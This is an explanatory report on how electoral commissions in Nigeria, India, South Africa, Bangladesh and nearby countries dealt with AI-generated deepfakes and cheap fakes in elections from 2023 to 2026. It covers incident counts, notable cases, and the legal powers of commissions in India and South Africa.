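# How electoral commissions in Africa and South Asia handled AI-generated content

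## Electoral commissions and the fear of deepfakes in 2023 and 2024

An electoral commission, which specialists call an electoral management body (EMB), is the public body that runs a country's elections or supervises the bodies that do. Most of its work is administrative, such as registering voters and parties, accepting nominations, printing ballots, staffing polling stations, counting votes and announcing results. Many commissions also enforce rules on how parties may campaign.

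In 2023 and 2024, electoral commissions in Africa and South Asia also had to deal with deepfakes, synthetic recordings that show real people saying or doing things they never said or did. Cheap AI tools could by then produce plausible ones. Nigeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan, India, South Africa, Sri Lanka and Ghana all held national elections in those two years, as did Indonesia, whose election bodies researchers often study alongside the others.

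### How the commissions differ

States usually create electoral commissions to make elections more legitimate, as Langford, Schiel and Wilson (2021) write in *The Rise of Electoral Management Bodies*. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on elections, sorts commissions into three models. In the independent model, an institution legally separate from the government runs elections. In the governmental model, a ministry or local authorities do. The mixed model combines the two.

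Every country in the table below has an independent commission.

| Country | Commission | Members | Who chooses the members |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Election Commission of India (ECI) | 3 | President, on the recommendation of the Prime Minister, the opposition leader and one minister |
| Pakistan | Election Commission of Pakistan (ECP) | 5 | A parliamentary committee, from names the Prime Minister sends after consulting the opposition leader |
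| Bangladesh | Bangladesh Election Commission | Up to 5 | President, from a search committee's list |
| Sri Lanka | Election Commission | 5 | President, on the recommendation of the Constitutional Council |
| Nigeria | Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC) | 13 | President, with Senate confirmation |
| South Africa | Electoral Commission (IEC) | 5 | President, on the National Assembly's recommendation |
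| Ghana | Electoral Commission | 7 | President, on the advice of the Council of State |
| Kenya | Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission (IEBC) | 7 | President, from a selection panel's list, with the National Assembly's approval |
| Indonesia | General Elections Commission (KPU) and Election Supervisory Body (Bawaslu) | 7 and 5 | Parliament, from a list the President submits |

*Independence in Electoral Management* (Joseph, 2021) distinguishes structural independence, which the law provides, from functional independence, which is how freely a commission acts in practice. A commission can be independent in law but not in practice if the government controls its budget, its hiring or the choice of its members. This distinction matters a good deal when a commission has to say whether a recording that embarrasses the governing party is genuine.

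India is the clearest example of the problem. According to Joseph, its commission was the first that a newly independent country wrote into its constitution. A December 2023 statute, published in The Gazette of India as *The Chief Election Commissioner and Other Election Commissioners* (2023), gives the power to recommend members to the Prime Minister, a cabinet minister whom the Prime Minister picks, and the leader of the opposition, so the government holds two of the three votes. The chief commissioner has the same protection against removal as a Supreme Court judge, but the other two commissioners can be removed on the chief's recommendation. The first two commissioners chosen under this law took office in March 2024, days before the general election campaign formally began.

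The challengers object that the law gave a minister a seat that the Supreme Court had earlier given to the Chief Justice. In September 2026, two of the court's judges split over whether a five-judge bench should hear the case, and the question went to the Chief Justice (Mohanty, 2026, *SC delivers split verdict on plea seeking Constitution Bench reference*). One of the two judges, Justice Dipankar Datta, warned of "executive control" over the commission (The New Indian Express, 2026, *PM-picked minister can't defy him*).

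South Africa keeps the governing party further from the first stage of selection. Under the *Electoral Commission Act, 1996*, the head of the Constitutional Court chairs a panel that draws up a shortlist of at least eight candidates. Its other members come from the Human Rights Commission, the Commission on Gender Equality and the office of the Public Protector, an ombudsman. The Act also provides for a separate Electoral Court. In Nigeria, the constitution bars party members from the commission, though Joseph notes that voters in a polarised country may still see the commissioners as partisan.

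Kenya's electoral commission had no commissioners from early 2023 until July 2025 because politicians could not agree on how to replace those who had left. Doubts about the commission are older than that. The Supreme Court annulled the presidential election of August 2017, in a crisis that arose without AI. *Understanding and Assessing Electoral Commission Independence* (2022), from the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, devotes a case study to that year under the heading "Separating fact from fiction".

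Under Indonesia's election law, Law 7 of the Republic of Indonesia (2017), the KPU runs elections, Bawaslu supervises them, and the DKPP rules on ethical breaches by officials of the other two. Bawaslu can hear complaints against the KPU, which must carry out Bawaslu's verdicts. Bawaslu also handles electoral crimes with the police through a joint centre. A false recording about a candidate may therefore be handled by a different body from one about the vote count, whereas in India or Nigeria one commission is responsible for both.

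### Five terms

*AI-generated content*, or synthetic media, is audio, images, video or text that an AI model produced or substantially altered. It does not have to be deceptive. For example, International IDEA's *Information and Electoral Integrity* (2025), a policy paper on West African commissions, has an AI-generated cover picture, which it credits to Microsoft's Copilot.

A *deepfake* is a narrower category than AI-generated content because it makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. An example would be a cloned voice of a commission's chair announcing that voting has moved to the following day.

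A *cheap fake* misleads without AI, for instance by cutting, slowing or miscaptioning a genuine recording. ITWeb's *IEC tool flags misinformation spread on socials* (2026) reported that during South Africa's municipal vote of November 2026, people posted real videos of polling staff out of context and claimed that something improper was going on.

*Disinformation* is false content spread knowingly, to deceive. *Misinformation* is false content spread without that intent. A party worker who invents and sends a message with the wrong polling date to keep a rival's supporters at home is spreading disinformation. A voter who believes the message and forwards it to relatives is spreading misinformation, even though the text is identical. Neither term depends on how the message was made. A commission might seek a penalty for the party worker, but the relatives only need the right date.

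### Why the job fell to commissions

Electoral commissions were not set up to examine audio files. Tom Rogers, Australia's former electoral commissioner, complained that after having to learn about disinformation, "we're being forced to become experts on AI". *Why Electoral Authorities Need an AI Framework* (Fernández Gibaja, 2025), which quotes him, followed more than a year of discussions with election officials and civil society groups in over 70 countries.

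One reason is that only the commission can state with authority where, when and with which documents people vote, so responding to forged notices on these points falls to it by default. The commission is often also the target. Tshikota (2026), in *Misinformation, disinformation and the threat to electoral integrity*, describes campaigns in South Africa that aim to discredit the commission itself. And because many commissions already police campaign conduct, parties bring them complaints about rivals' doctored videos as well as torn posters.

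A commission's response also depends on what the law allows. Joseph points out that parliaments can adapt an ordinary statute to new technology and social media far more easily than a constitution. They can also use that flexibility to take powers away, as Canada's parliament did in 2014 when it restricted what the chief electoral officer could say to the public.

Commissions work with other organisations. Asplund, Bicu and colleagues' *Review of the 2024 Super-Cycle Year of Elections*, published by International IDEA, concludes that threats to an election often exceed any one commission's mandate or capacity. South Africa has the most explicit division of labour. Members of the public report suspect content to Real411, an online complaints service. Its committee can refer a case to the commission, the police, the Human Rights Commission, the Press Ombud (who hears complaints against news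 publishers) or the Electoral Court, according to *LGE 2026* (2026) from SAnews, the government's news agency. Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and the non-profit Moxii Africa have signed a cooperation agreement with the commission, according to SAnews' *IEC enters into partnership to counter disinformation* (2026), which does not list X. The government's communication service and the state research council held a briefing on AI and elections in the last days of the 2026 campaign, which Mzekandaba (2026) covered in *AI exacerbates election disinformation, say experts*.

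Elsewhere, state regulators hold more of the power over what stays online. India's information technology ministry and the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority can order platforms to block content, and Indonesia's communications ministry blocks sites and posts. Nigeria's National Broadcasting Commission licenses and fines radio and television stations but has much less control over WhatsApp. Independent fact-checkers do much of the verification in all these countries.

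If a ministry under the governing party blocks content for an electoral commission, the opposition may see it as government censorship, whatever the commission asked for. Sri Lanka offers a less contentious model of cooperation. Its commission ran a joint emergency unit with the national Disaster Management Centre for the 2024 elections, though responding to floods is less partisan than blocking content.

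### The elections in question

In 2024 about 1.6 billion people voted in 74 national elections. Asplund and colleagues attribute the high number of elections to four-year and five-year electoral calendars, which coincide every twenty years.

| Date | Country | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2023 | Nigeria | President and National Assembly |
| 7 January 2024 | Bangladesh | Parliament |
| 8 February 2024 | Pakistan | National and provincial assemblies |
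| 14 February 2024 | Indonesia | President and legislatures |
| 19 April to 1 June 2024 | India | Lower house of parliament |
| 29 May 2024 | South Africa | National and provincial legislatures |
| 21 September and 14 November 2024 | Sri Lanka | President, then parliament |
| 27 November 2024 | Indonesia | Governors, regents and mayors |
| 7 December 2024 | Ghana | President and parliament |
| 6 and 11 November 2025 | India | Bihar state assembly |
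| 12 February 2026 | Bangladesh | Parliament |
| Spring 2026 | India | Several state assemblies, including West Bengal and Tamil Nadu |
| 4 November 2026 | South Africa | Municipal councils |
| 16 January 2027 | Nigeria | President and National Assembly |
| 6 February 2027 | Nigeria | Governors and state assemblies |

The Nigerian dates for 2027 come from INEC's *Full Election Calendar & Timetable*. THISDAYLIVE's *INEC Forecloses Changing 2027 Election Timetable, Says Polls Can't Be Shifted* (2026) reported on 1 November that the commission had ruled out moving them. Kenya voted in August 2022, before the period, and votes next in August 2027. Bangladesh appears twice because an uprising brought down the government in August 2024. The commissioners who had run that January's election resigned a month later, so different commissioners handled the 2026 vote.

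### What people feared before 2024

In 2019 the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron had already described a convincing fake that appears on the eve of an election, when voters have time to see it but nobody has time to disprove it. They also warned of a "liar's dividend", in which a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake because the public knows that fakes exist.

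Generative AI spread this worry beyond specialists. In May 2023, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing that the power of language models to persuade and mislead was among his greatest concerns, with an election coming the next year. In November 2023, India's Prime Minister, Narendra Modi, warned publicly about deepfakes, and within days his information technology minister called online platforms to a meeting. In a World Economic Forum survey that autumn, almost 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the following two years. The Forum published the result in January 2024, the week after Bangladesh voted.

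African election specialists had more specific concerns. Samson Itodo, who leads the Nigerian civic group Yiaga Africa, described them in International IDEA's 2024 commentary *Artificial Intelligence and the integrity of African elections*, written after a conference of commissions and observers from 22 African countries. He wrote that political actors could impersonate election officials, clone a commission's results management process, or use AI-generated falsehoods to discredit the commission and keep voters away. His account gives more weight to fake officials than to fake candidates, who were the focus of the American debate.

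In October 2023 the researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that false stories were already plentiful and easy to make, but had limited effect because few people wanted them or came across them. More realistic fakes would add little, since a miscaptioned photograph could already mislead people. On this view, a commission that spent its budget on detecting deepfakes would be addressing the wrong problem.

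The disagreement is about whether a shortage of convincing fakes ever limited the spread of misinformation, and the answer could differ from country to country. Much of the research on who sees misinformation came from the United States and Europe, where investigators could track people's browsing or their public feeds. In West Africa, International IDEA's policy paper describes claims moving from social media into private WhatsApp groups and then by word of mouth, which people there call "pavement radio". A recording in a familiar voice can reach people who cannot read and spreads well through these channels, while a commission's written correction may not.

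## How much AI-generated content circulated, and who made it

The 2024 elections let researchers test these rival forecasts. Their counts range from fewer than a dozen items to 650,000 messages, largely because they counted different things. Some groups collected news reports, others tallied fact-checks, and one researcher gathered WhatsApp messages from users' phones in Indian villages.

### Worldwide lists of incidents

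The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, compiled the largest of the international lists. *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) records 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year. When it released the data, IPIE (2025) explained that it had tried to capture every reported political use of generative AI, working from news coverage around the world. An incident is therefore an event that a journalist wrote about, and it might be one forged photograph or a campaign of thousands of posts. Four-fifths of the countries had at least one incident, and 90% of incidents involved making content such as audio messages, images and videos.

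The incidents cluster in a few countries. India and the United States had 30 each, so India alone accounted for one in seven, according to *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a study by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups. Only eight countries reached double figures. Madagascar, Mauritania, Mozambique and the Maldives were among the countries with the fewest incidents, some of which had only one. CIVICUS offers several explanations for low numbers: fewer journalists cover these elections, fewer people are online, and some governments restrict speech. Thin news coverage seriously hampers comparisons between continents, because a list drawn from the news cannot distinguish a campaign with little AI content from one that few reporters followed. The low African figures are therefore weak evidence of how much AI content voters there received on WhatsApp.

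IPIE classed 69% of the incidents as having a harmful role in the election. That share also depends on what the news covered. A reporter is more likely to write about a forged confession than about a party that used AI to translate its manifesto, so harmful uses are probably overrepresented in the list. CIVICUS wrongly describes all 215 incidents as deepfake disinformation. IPIE included every political use, and CIVICUS itself reports that 38% of the incidents involving national parties and candidates were beneficial.

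In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan sorted all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of the 2024 elections by intent rather than harm. They called a case deceptive if someone had used AI to make viewers believe something false. Parodies, chatbots that gave voters wrong answers, and candidates who openly used AI to translate a speech all counted as non-deceptive. Half of the cases (39) showed no deceptive intent. The share rises to 53% without four financial scams that used politicians' faces. Of the 22 cases in which candidates or their supporters used AI to campaign, 19 appeared to be attempts to improve campaign material.

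The two researchers then estimated that none of the 39 deceptive items would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI. The researchers concluded that AI had not removed any important obstacle to political falsehood, which supports the argument that Simon, Altay and Mercier made in 2023.

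A few hundred dollars is little for a national campaign but a lot for a ward candidate or an angry supporter in most of the countries covered here. At the briefing Mzekandaba reported on, Tom Gshlain, who monitors social media at South Africa's Centre for Analytics and Behavioural Change, said that making anyone appear to say anything can now cost less than a mobile data bundle. The cost estimates are for single items and do not account for an operator who wants a thousand different messages.

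The international lists also differ in how many cases they include. WIRED listed 78 and IPIE 215, while the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, listed 133 after starting in September 2023. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such small totals could mean either that there were few deepfakes or that the databases missed many.

### Fact-checks and WhatsApp messages in India

Counts from a single country give a better idea of proportion because they also include falsehoods made without AI. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking website, published 258 fact-checks on the general election in English, Hindi and Bangla between 1 March and 31 May 2024. *2024 Elections Report* (Jacob, 2024) found that 12 of them, or 4.7%, dealt with AI-generated claims. Nine of these were voice clones and three were altered videos.

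Old or unrelated footage was far more common than AI-generated content, with 111 fact-checks, or 43% of the total. Another 53 concerned cropped, edited or otherwise manipulated material. In one AI case, two videos used fake graphics and the cloned voices of Hindi news anchors to show an opposition candidate in West Delhi leading the polls. In another, a phone call made with voice cloning was passed off as a recording of the politician Swati Maliwal describing an assault to a well-known YouTuber.

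Other Indian monitors reported similar patterns. Logically Facts (2024) debunked 224 pieces of misinformation between 1 February and 4 June and found that cheap fakes, edited videos and old footage dominated. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which ran a public tipline, wrote for the World Economic Forum (2024) that it saw fewer deepfake videos than clips with synthetic audio. Mayank Vatsa, whose department at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur built a detection tool, told BOOM that he had expected to process 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes, but the actual number over three months was 800 to 1,000. He said that most deepfake research had focused on English, and that making good deepfakes in Hindi or a regional language took money and a dedicated team. If he is right, India's numbers were low in 2024 because of an obstacle that better tools would remove.

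All of these figures are based on material that somebody had already found suspicious. Kiran Garimella, a researcher at Rutgers University in the United States, instead started from what people received. *Generative AI and Political Discourse* describes how about 400 volunteers from three villages donated data from more than 1,000 WhatsApp groups. From over a million pieces of content, Garimella's team took the 2,000 or so that WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023 and inspected each one by hand. Fewer than a dozen, or less than 0.6%, were AI-generated. In spring 2024, with voting under way, Garimella estimated that "maybe 1%" of the content the researchers were seeing came from AI, according to BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*.

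BOOM's share is about eight times Garimella's, but both can be correct because BOOM divided its AI items by the falsehoods it had debunked, while Garimella divided by everything that went viral, including greetings, jokes and true news. Several of the AI items in the WhatsApp sample would hardly have interested a fact-checker, such as those showing muscular Hindu gods, or Gandhi rushing spinning wheels to Gaza as a joke about non-violence. Others were misleading, such as glossy pictures of a railway station in Ayodhya.

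Neither percentage measures what voters saw, because each debunked claim counts once, however many people came across it. Suppose each of the 246 other falsehoods that BOOM debunked reached 1 million people. If each of the 12 AI items reached 10 million, AI would account for 120 million of 366 million views, or 33%. If each reached only 100,000, the share would be about 0.5%. Even the 33% would be a share of views of debunked falsehoods, which are a small part of what voters see on their phones. If those falsehoods made up 5% of the political content people saw, AI falsehoods would make up less than 2%.

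Fact-checkers also choose what to check, which could raise or lower the measured AI share. They may favour deepfakes because readers find them interesting, or miss good ones because nobody reports them. Garimella's sample avoids that problem, but it is a convenience sample from one northern state, Uttar Pradesh, and predates the campaign by several months. The researchers detected no AI-written text in it, perhaps because Hindi text generators were still poor in 2023, or because the text was impossible to tell from human writing.

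Meta, which has far more data than any of these groups, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms around the 2024 elections. But CIVICUS complains that Meta gave little detail and that other platforms published no comparable report.

### What people used it for

An electoral commission would treat some items in these counts very differently from others. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) combines two tracking projects and sorts the 2024 cases by what people used AI for. Its categories include informing, campaigning, dissenting, disinforming, defaming and "impostering". Cases from Asia and Africa show how much these activities differ.

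The best-known open use of AI in a campaign was in Indonesia. In January 2024 Erwin Aksa, a deputy chair of the Golkar party, posted a video in which Suharto, the general who ruled the country for three decades, urged people to vote for Golkar's candidates. Aksa's post said that the video was AI-made, so viewers had little reason to think it genuine. But Suharto had died in 2008 and could not consent to the political message attributed to him.

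Golkar was backing Prabowo Subianto, Suharto's former son-in-law, for president. Prabowo's own campaign used AI to draw him as a cuddly cartoon. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that this helped to soften the image of a former general whom critics accuse of human rights abuses. An illustrator could have drawn the cartoon cheaply. Voters might well object to it as propaganda, but it deceives nobody about a fact, so a commission that polices false statements would have nothing to correct.

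Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, had been in prison since August 2023, and the authorities were obstructing his party's rallies. In December the party held a rally online and played a speech in a clone of Khan's voice, with a caption saying that the voice was AI-generated. Party staff had written the script from notes Khan passed to lawyers, and a commercial voice-cloning tool had produced the audio. The party used the same method for a victory speech after the vote in February 2024. Khan never spoke these words aloud, so the recordings fit the usual definition of a deepfake, but he had authorised them and the party disclosed how it made them. A rule against all synthetic voices would have barred these recordings without stopping the person who made a fake Khan recording just before polling day.

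In March 2024 a daughter of Jacob Zuma, South Africa's former president, shared a video on X in which Donald Trump appeared to endorse uMkhonto weSizwe (MK), the new party Zuma led. CIPESA, a technology policy organisation working in eastern and southern Africa, lists it with a manipulated 2009 video in which the rapper Eminem seems to support a rival party, the Economic Freedom Fighters. Many viewers probably took both as jokes, but a false endorsement from a South African public figure would be harder to dismiss. Before the 2026 municipal vote, for example, Gshlain cited a video made to look like Nelson Mandela, who died in 2013, advising people not to vote for the ANC.

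Automated text is harder to notice than video. According to CIPESA, a network of 464 accounts sent more than 650,000 messages before Rwanda's election of July 2024, or about 1,400 per account. The messages attacked critics of the government and imitated support from ordinary citizens. Researchers at Clemson University had exposed the network and found that its operators were using AI tools to write posts. A database of incidents would record the entire operation as one entry, the same as the Eminem video. No single message needed to be false, and most would have contained no claim for a fact-checker to check. The argument about the cost of a single fake applies least well to this kind of operation, because the operators were trying to create the appearance of a crowd.

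Sexualised fakes are meant to humiliate women rather than persuade voters of a claim. Before Bangladesh's January 2024 election, a fabricated video showed Rumeen Farhana, an opposition politician and outspoken critic of the government, in a bikini. Her party was boycotting the election, so she was not a candidate, and a rule that protected only candidates would not have covered her. CIVICUS quotes a warning by Altay and Mercier that too much attention to elections can obscure this sort of abuse, in which fake nudes drive women out of public life. Counts probably understate it too, because victims have good reason not to publicise such images and fact-checkers draw attention to them by debunking them.

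### Who made it

IPIE could not identify a source for 46% of its 215 incidents. Parties and candidates produced 25%, foreign actors 20%, and others the remaining 9%. About four-fifths of the untraceable cases involved suspected political manipulation, according to CIVICUS. Paid commercial firms were involved in 6% of incidents, or about 13 cases, and appeared to work alone in most of them.

On these figures, a party or candidate was the known maker in only a quarter of cases, roughly 54 incidents worldwide, and more than a third of those were constructive uses. Electoral commissions have the most power over registered parties, so the makers they can most easily reach account for a small part of the harmful material, unless parties were also behind many of the anonymous items. That is quite possible, since a party has good reason to keep its name off a damaging fake.

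Interviews with Indian content creators in *Generative Propaganda* (2025) help explain why so much of the material has no known author. Creators with reputations to protect were cautious. One influencer had become stricter about facts after being arrested. The founder of a social media marketing firm cited fear of legal retribution as a leading reason for posting little AI-generated content. Because of the legal risk, several AI company founders had turned down requests they considered unethical.

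Anonymous accounts run by troll groups or content farms face much weaker constraints. Their owners can delete old posts, change the account's name and sell it to someone who gets the audience without the record. Legal risk therefore seems to discourage the makers the authorities could find anyway, and it may also push work towards those they cannot find.

A commission seems to have a better chance of finding the party account that shared a video than the person who generated it. Jacob found that slightly more than half of the 258 election claims that BOOM checked in 2024 had appeared on verified accounts. On X, verified accounts of the governing BJP spread misinformation in at least 11 instances, those of the opposition Congress in at least six, and those of the Trinamool Congress, a party based in West Bengal, in four. These numbers cover misinformation of every kind, most of it made without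 AI.

### Whether the volume rose after 2024

Bangladesh is the best place to look for a trend, because researchers counted AI-generated content around its February 2026 election in several ways. Dismislab, a Bangladeshi research group that studies misinformation, pooled the work of nine fact-checking organisations, which debunked 1,185 distinct political falsehoods between 11 December 2025, when the commission announced the election schedule, and 20 February 2026. Of these, 528 concerned the election, including 95 from the 48 hours between the end of campaigning and polling day, according to Prothom Alo's *1,185 political disinformation cases in 72 days; 45pc linked to polls*. About 12% of the election falsehoods involved AI, according to Raso's *2026 election misinformation trends*.

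Three other counts used different samples. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) describes a study that drew only on fact-checks of AI-generated content about parties, politicians and the electoral process. Global Voices' *The social media battlefield* (2026) reports a count by The Daily Star, a Dhaka newspaper, of AI-generated items on Facebook. Dawn's *Bangladesh election* covers a study that followed 615 Facebook pages and profiles known for disinformation or hate speech.

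| Who counted | What they sampled | Items in the sample | AI items | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismislab (Raso) | Election falsehoods that nine organisations debunked | 528 | About 63 | 12% |
| Study in Global Voices | Fact-checks of AI-generated content | AI cases only | 72 | Not applicable |
| The Daily Star, in Global Voices | AI-generated items on Facebook | AI items only | Nearly 97 | Not applicable |
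| Monitoring study in Dawn | Posts from 615 suspect pages and profiles | 220 | 58 | 26% |

The first two rows rest on fact-checks and have similar shares. The share in the last row is more than twice as high, as one would expect from a sample of accounts chosen for their bad record. This sample has the advantage of showing who was responsible. Pages and profiles that favoured the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami posted 27 of the 58 AI items, those that favoured the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) posted 17, and those that favoured the Awami League, which the 2024 uprising had driven from power, posted 14.

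The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that cheap fakes outnumbered deepfakes by more than 20 to one in Bangladesh's 2024 election, so deepfakes made up less than 5% of the two combined. In 2026, AI-generated content made up 12% of the election falsehoods that fact-checkers debunked. These shares are only roughly comparable. The 2026 figure counts all AI-generated content, not just deepfakes, which exaggerates the increase. But the 2026 total also includes false claims of every type, such as invented quotations that needed no image or recording, which hides part of the increase. The 2024 election was also much less competitive because the main opposition boycotted it. AI's share of the falsehoods probably did rise, perhaps to two or three times its earlier level.

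Many early worries were about fake statements by famous people, but in 2026 Bangladeshis also saw AI-generated videos of invented voters. In one clip from January, a man presented as a Hindu voter says that Hindus will vote for the scales, the symbol of Jamaat, and urges people to reject the BNP. It passed 1.6 million views, according to The Daily Star's *They look like voters. They're AI*. The clip imitates no real person, so it is not strictly a deepfake, and a rule or detection team that covered only impersonation would miss it. In Dismislab's total, it would count the same as a fake that a few hundred people saw.

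Older kinds of fakes continued to circulate. The fact-checking group FactWatch found that a photograph appearing to show a student leader named Kayem next to the man accused of shooting the activist Osman Hadi was also AI-generated.

South Africa's figures for its municipal elections of November 2026 count complaints rather than the amount of AI-generated content in circulation. Real411, the complaints service, received 184 complaints between 31 July and 31 August, 60% of them related to the elections, according to Moxii Africa's *Electoral stakeholders target online disinformation ahead of local government elections*. By 20 October the commission had reported more than 700 complaints, many involving misused photographs or AI-generated content (Patel, 2026, *IEC receives over 700 election misinformation complaints, enlists Google, Meta and TikTok*). Two days after the vote, Moxii Africa's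 *IEC emerges as major disinformation target as vote counting continues* still put the number of reported items at about 700. The last weeks of a campaign are usually the busiest, so either the two totals cover different things or one repeats the other.

The commission reported 34 complaints at its briefing during the count. Based on percentages in ITWeb, 20 of these concerned X, eight TikTok, three Facebook and three WhatsApp. The complaints included hate speech, harassment and incitement to violence as well as false claims. WhatsApp's small share may only mean that people seldom report what they receive in private groups. None of the South African totals separates AI-generated content from the rest, so they cannot show that it increased.

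In South Africa, Gshlain's centre found AI-generated videos, posts and party scorecards on Facebook, X and TikTok. In the week of the vote, the fact-checking organisation Africa Check examined an image of President Cyril Ramaphosa leaning out of a car window and throwing money to people. A detector rated it highly likely to be AI-generated, according to allAfrica's *Ignore AI-Generated Image of ANC Leader Ramaphosa 'Buying Votes'* (2026). Avi Moodley, an AI specialist at the state research council, told the October briefing that such a flood of content was unprecedented, but gave no figures for this election or earlier ones.

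India held state elections almost continuously after its general election. Maharashtra, Haryana, Jharkhand and Jammu and Kashmir voted in the second half of 2024, and BOOM published 40 fact-checks about those campaigns. One was about a video of the Maharashtra politician Uddhav Thackeray that had been cropped to suggest he had admitted to eating beef. The cropping required no AI. Alt News, another Indian fact-checking site, collected AI cases from 2025, including a synthetic image of the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi beside a woman whom the caption called a drug lord's daughter. Its staff confirmed that the image was fake by generating a nearly identical one from the old photograph it was based on. The collection also includes a video that the Aam Aadmi Party shared before Delhi's state election.

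Indian parties also published AI videos under their own names, unlike the mostly anonymous fakes that BOOM found in 2024. In September 2025, two months before Bihar voted, the state's Congress branch posted a video in which Prime Minister Narendra Modi's late mother scolds him in a dream. A court in Patna ordered its removal. The same month, the BJP's branch in Assam, one of the states that voted in spring 2026, posted a video that imagined Muslims taking over the state if the party lost power. These two cases are too few to show whether AI's share of Indian election falsehoods has changed from BOOM's 12 in 258.

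## Legal powers over parties and candidates

A court in Patna, not India's electoral commission, ordered the removal of the 2025 AI-generated video in which Narendra Modi's late mother scolds him. Commissions have their own powers over parties, but these vary widely and often depend on a court. These powers come from the constitution, the electoral statute, a code of conduct, and general criminal or cybercrime law.

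| Source of authority | Example | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | India, Article 324 | Anyone involved in an election, on matters no statute covers | The commission, by its own order | Short campaign bans |
| Electoral statute | South Africa's ban on false election information | Everyone | Courts | Ten years in prison, or deregistration of a party |
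| Code without statutory force | India's Model Code of Conduct | Parties and candidates | The commission | Loss of a party's official recognition |
| Code under a statute | South Africa's Disinformation Code | Parties, candidates and people acting for them | Courts | Same as the statute |
| Criminal and cybercrime law | India's Information Technology Act | Everyone | Police and criminal courts | Three years in prison for online cheating by impersonation |

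Most of these powers apply whether or not anyone used AI, so a commission rarely needs a deepfake law to act against a fabricated confession. The usual obstacles are identifying who made it and getting a penalty in time.

### India: wide powers and weak penalties

Article 324 of India's constitution gives the Election Commission "superintendence, direction and control" of elections. In *Mohinder Singh Gill v Chief Election Commissioner* (1977), the Supreme Court held that this lets the commission act where Parliament has made no law, but that the commission must follow any valid law that exists. The commission can therefore respond to a new technology before Parliament legislates on it. But Article 324 creates no offences, so the commission cannot use it to fine or imprison anyone.

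India's Model Code of Conduct is a set of campaign rules that grew out of agreement among the parties and takes effect when the commission announces an election. Under the code, parties are to avoid criticising rivals on the basis of unverified allegations or distortion, which would cover most deceptive deepfakes, but the code has no statutory force. The commission enforces it with notices, public censure and short campaign bans. In April 2019, for example, it barred Yogi Adityanath, the chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, from campaigning for 72 hours over a speech. It can also suspend or withdraw its recognition of a party that defies the code, which puts the party's reserved ballot symbol at risk.

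A parliamentary committee recommended in 2013 that the code become law. The commission has opposed this, arguing that an election lasts about 45 days and court cases take much longer.

Under the Representation of the People Act, 1951, a candidate, their agent, or anyone acting with the candidate's consent commits a "corrupt practice" by knowingly publishing a false statement of fact about a rival's personal character or conduct to damage the rival's chances. A High Court can cancel the winner's election for this, and the offender can lose the right to stand for up to six years. But a voter or losing candidate can bring the case only after the result, which is why timing worries the commission. If a supporter published the statement, the petitioner must also prove that the candidate consented, which will usually not be possible when a deepfake is anonymous.

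In spring 2024 a lawyers' group asked the Delhi High Court to make India's election commission act against deepfakes. On 2 May, two weeks after voting had begun, the judges declined to issue directions in the middle of an election, but told the commission to decide on the group's request by 6 May. On 6 May the commission instructed parties to take down deepfakes within three hours of learning of them. The court had left what to do about deepfakes to the commission, which had only the Model Code and its constitutional power to back the instruction.

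On 10 and 13 January 2025, weeks before Delhi's state election, the governing party, the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP), posted AI-generated videos of Modi and the home minister, Amit Shah, on X. Delhi Police opened a criminal case over the "objectionable" videos within days, as Joy (2025) reported in *Delhi Assembly Elections 2025*. On 16 January the commission issued an advisory urging all parties to label AI material.

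One of the videos put the faces of leaders of the BJP, Modi's party, on the villains of a Bollywood film scene and replaced the dialogue with talk about the Delhi election. Few viewers can have mistaken it for a real conversation, so it was closer to satire than to forgery. Delhi Police answer to the home ministry, which Shah headed. Joy reports nothing to suggest that Shah directed the case, but an opposition party could reasonably doubt that the police would have been as quick to pursue a video mocking the AAP. Police can act faster than a court hearing an election petition and can investigate people outside the parties, but they lack the independence from government that a commission is meant to have.

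### South Africa: heavy penalties that only courts can impose

South Africa's ban on false election information is much broader than India's. The *Electoral Act, 1998 (Act No. 73 of 1998)* governs national and provincial elections, and Parliament of South Africa's *Local Government* (2000), usually known as the Municipal Electoral Act, governs local ones. Both forbid anyone to publish false information in order to disrupt or prevent an election, to influence it by creating hostility or fear, or to affect how it is run or who wins. The 1998 Act's section on penalties allows a fine or up to ten years in prison.

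Since every party campaigns to influence the outcome, the third of these intentions excludes almost nobody. Much then depends on what counts as false information, which the courts partly settled in a case about a text message. In March 2014 the Democratic Alliance (DA), then the main opposition, texted voters that an official report showed how President Jacob Zuma had stolen public money to build a home. The governing ANC went to the High Court on 27 March. According to the judgment in *African National Congress v Democratic Alliance and Another*, it wanted the court to stop the messages and make the DA text a retraction at its own expense. The ANC lost in the High Court but won in the Electoral Court the day before the vote. In January 2015, eight months after the election, the Constitutional Court found for the DA. The leading judgment held that the ban covers false statements of fact,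 not opinions, and that the message was an interpretation of the report.

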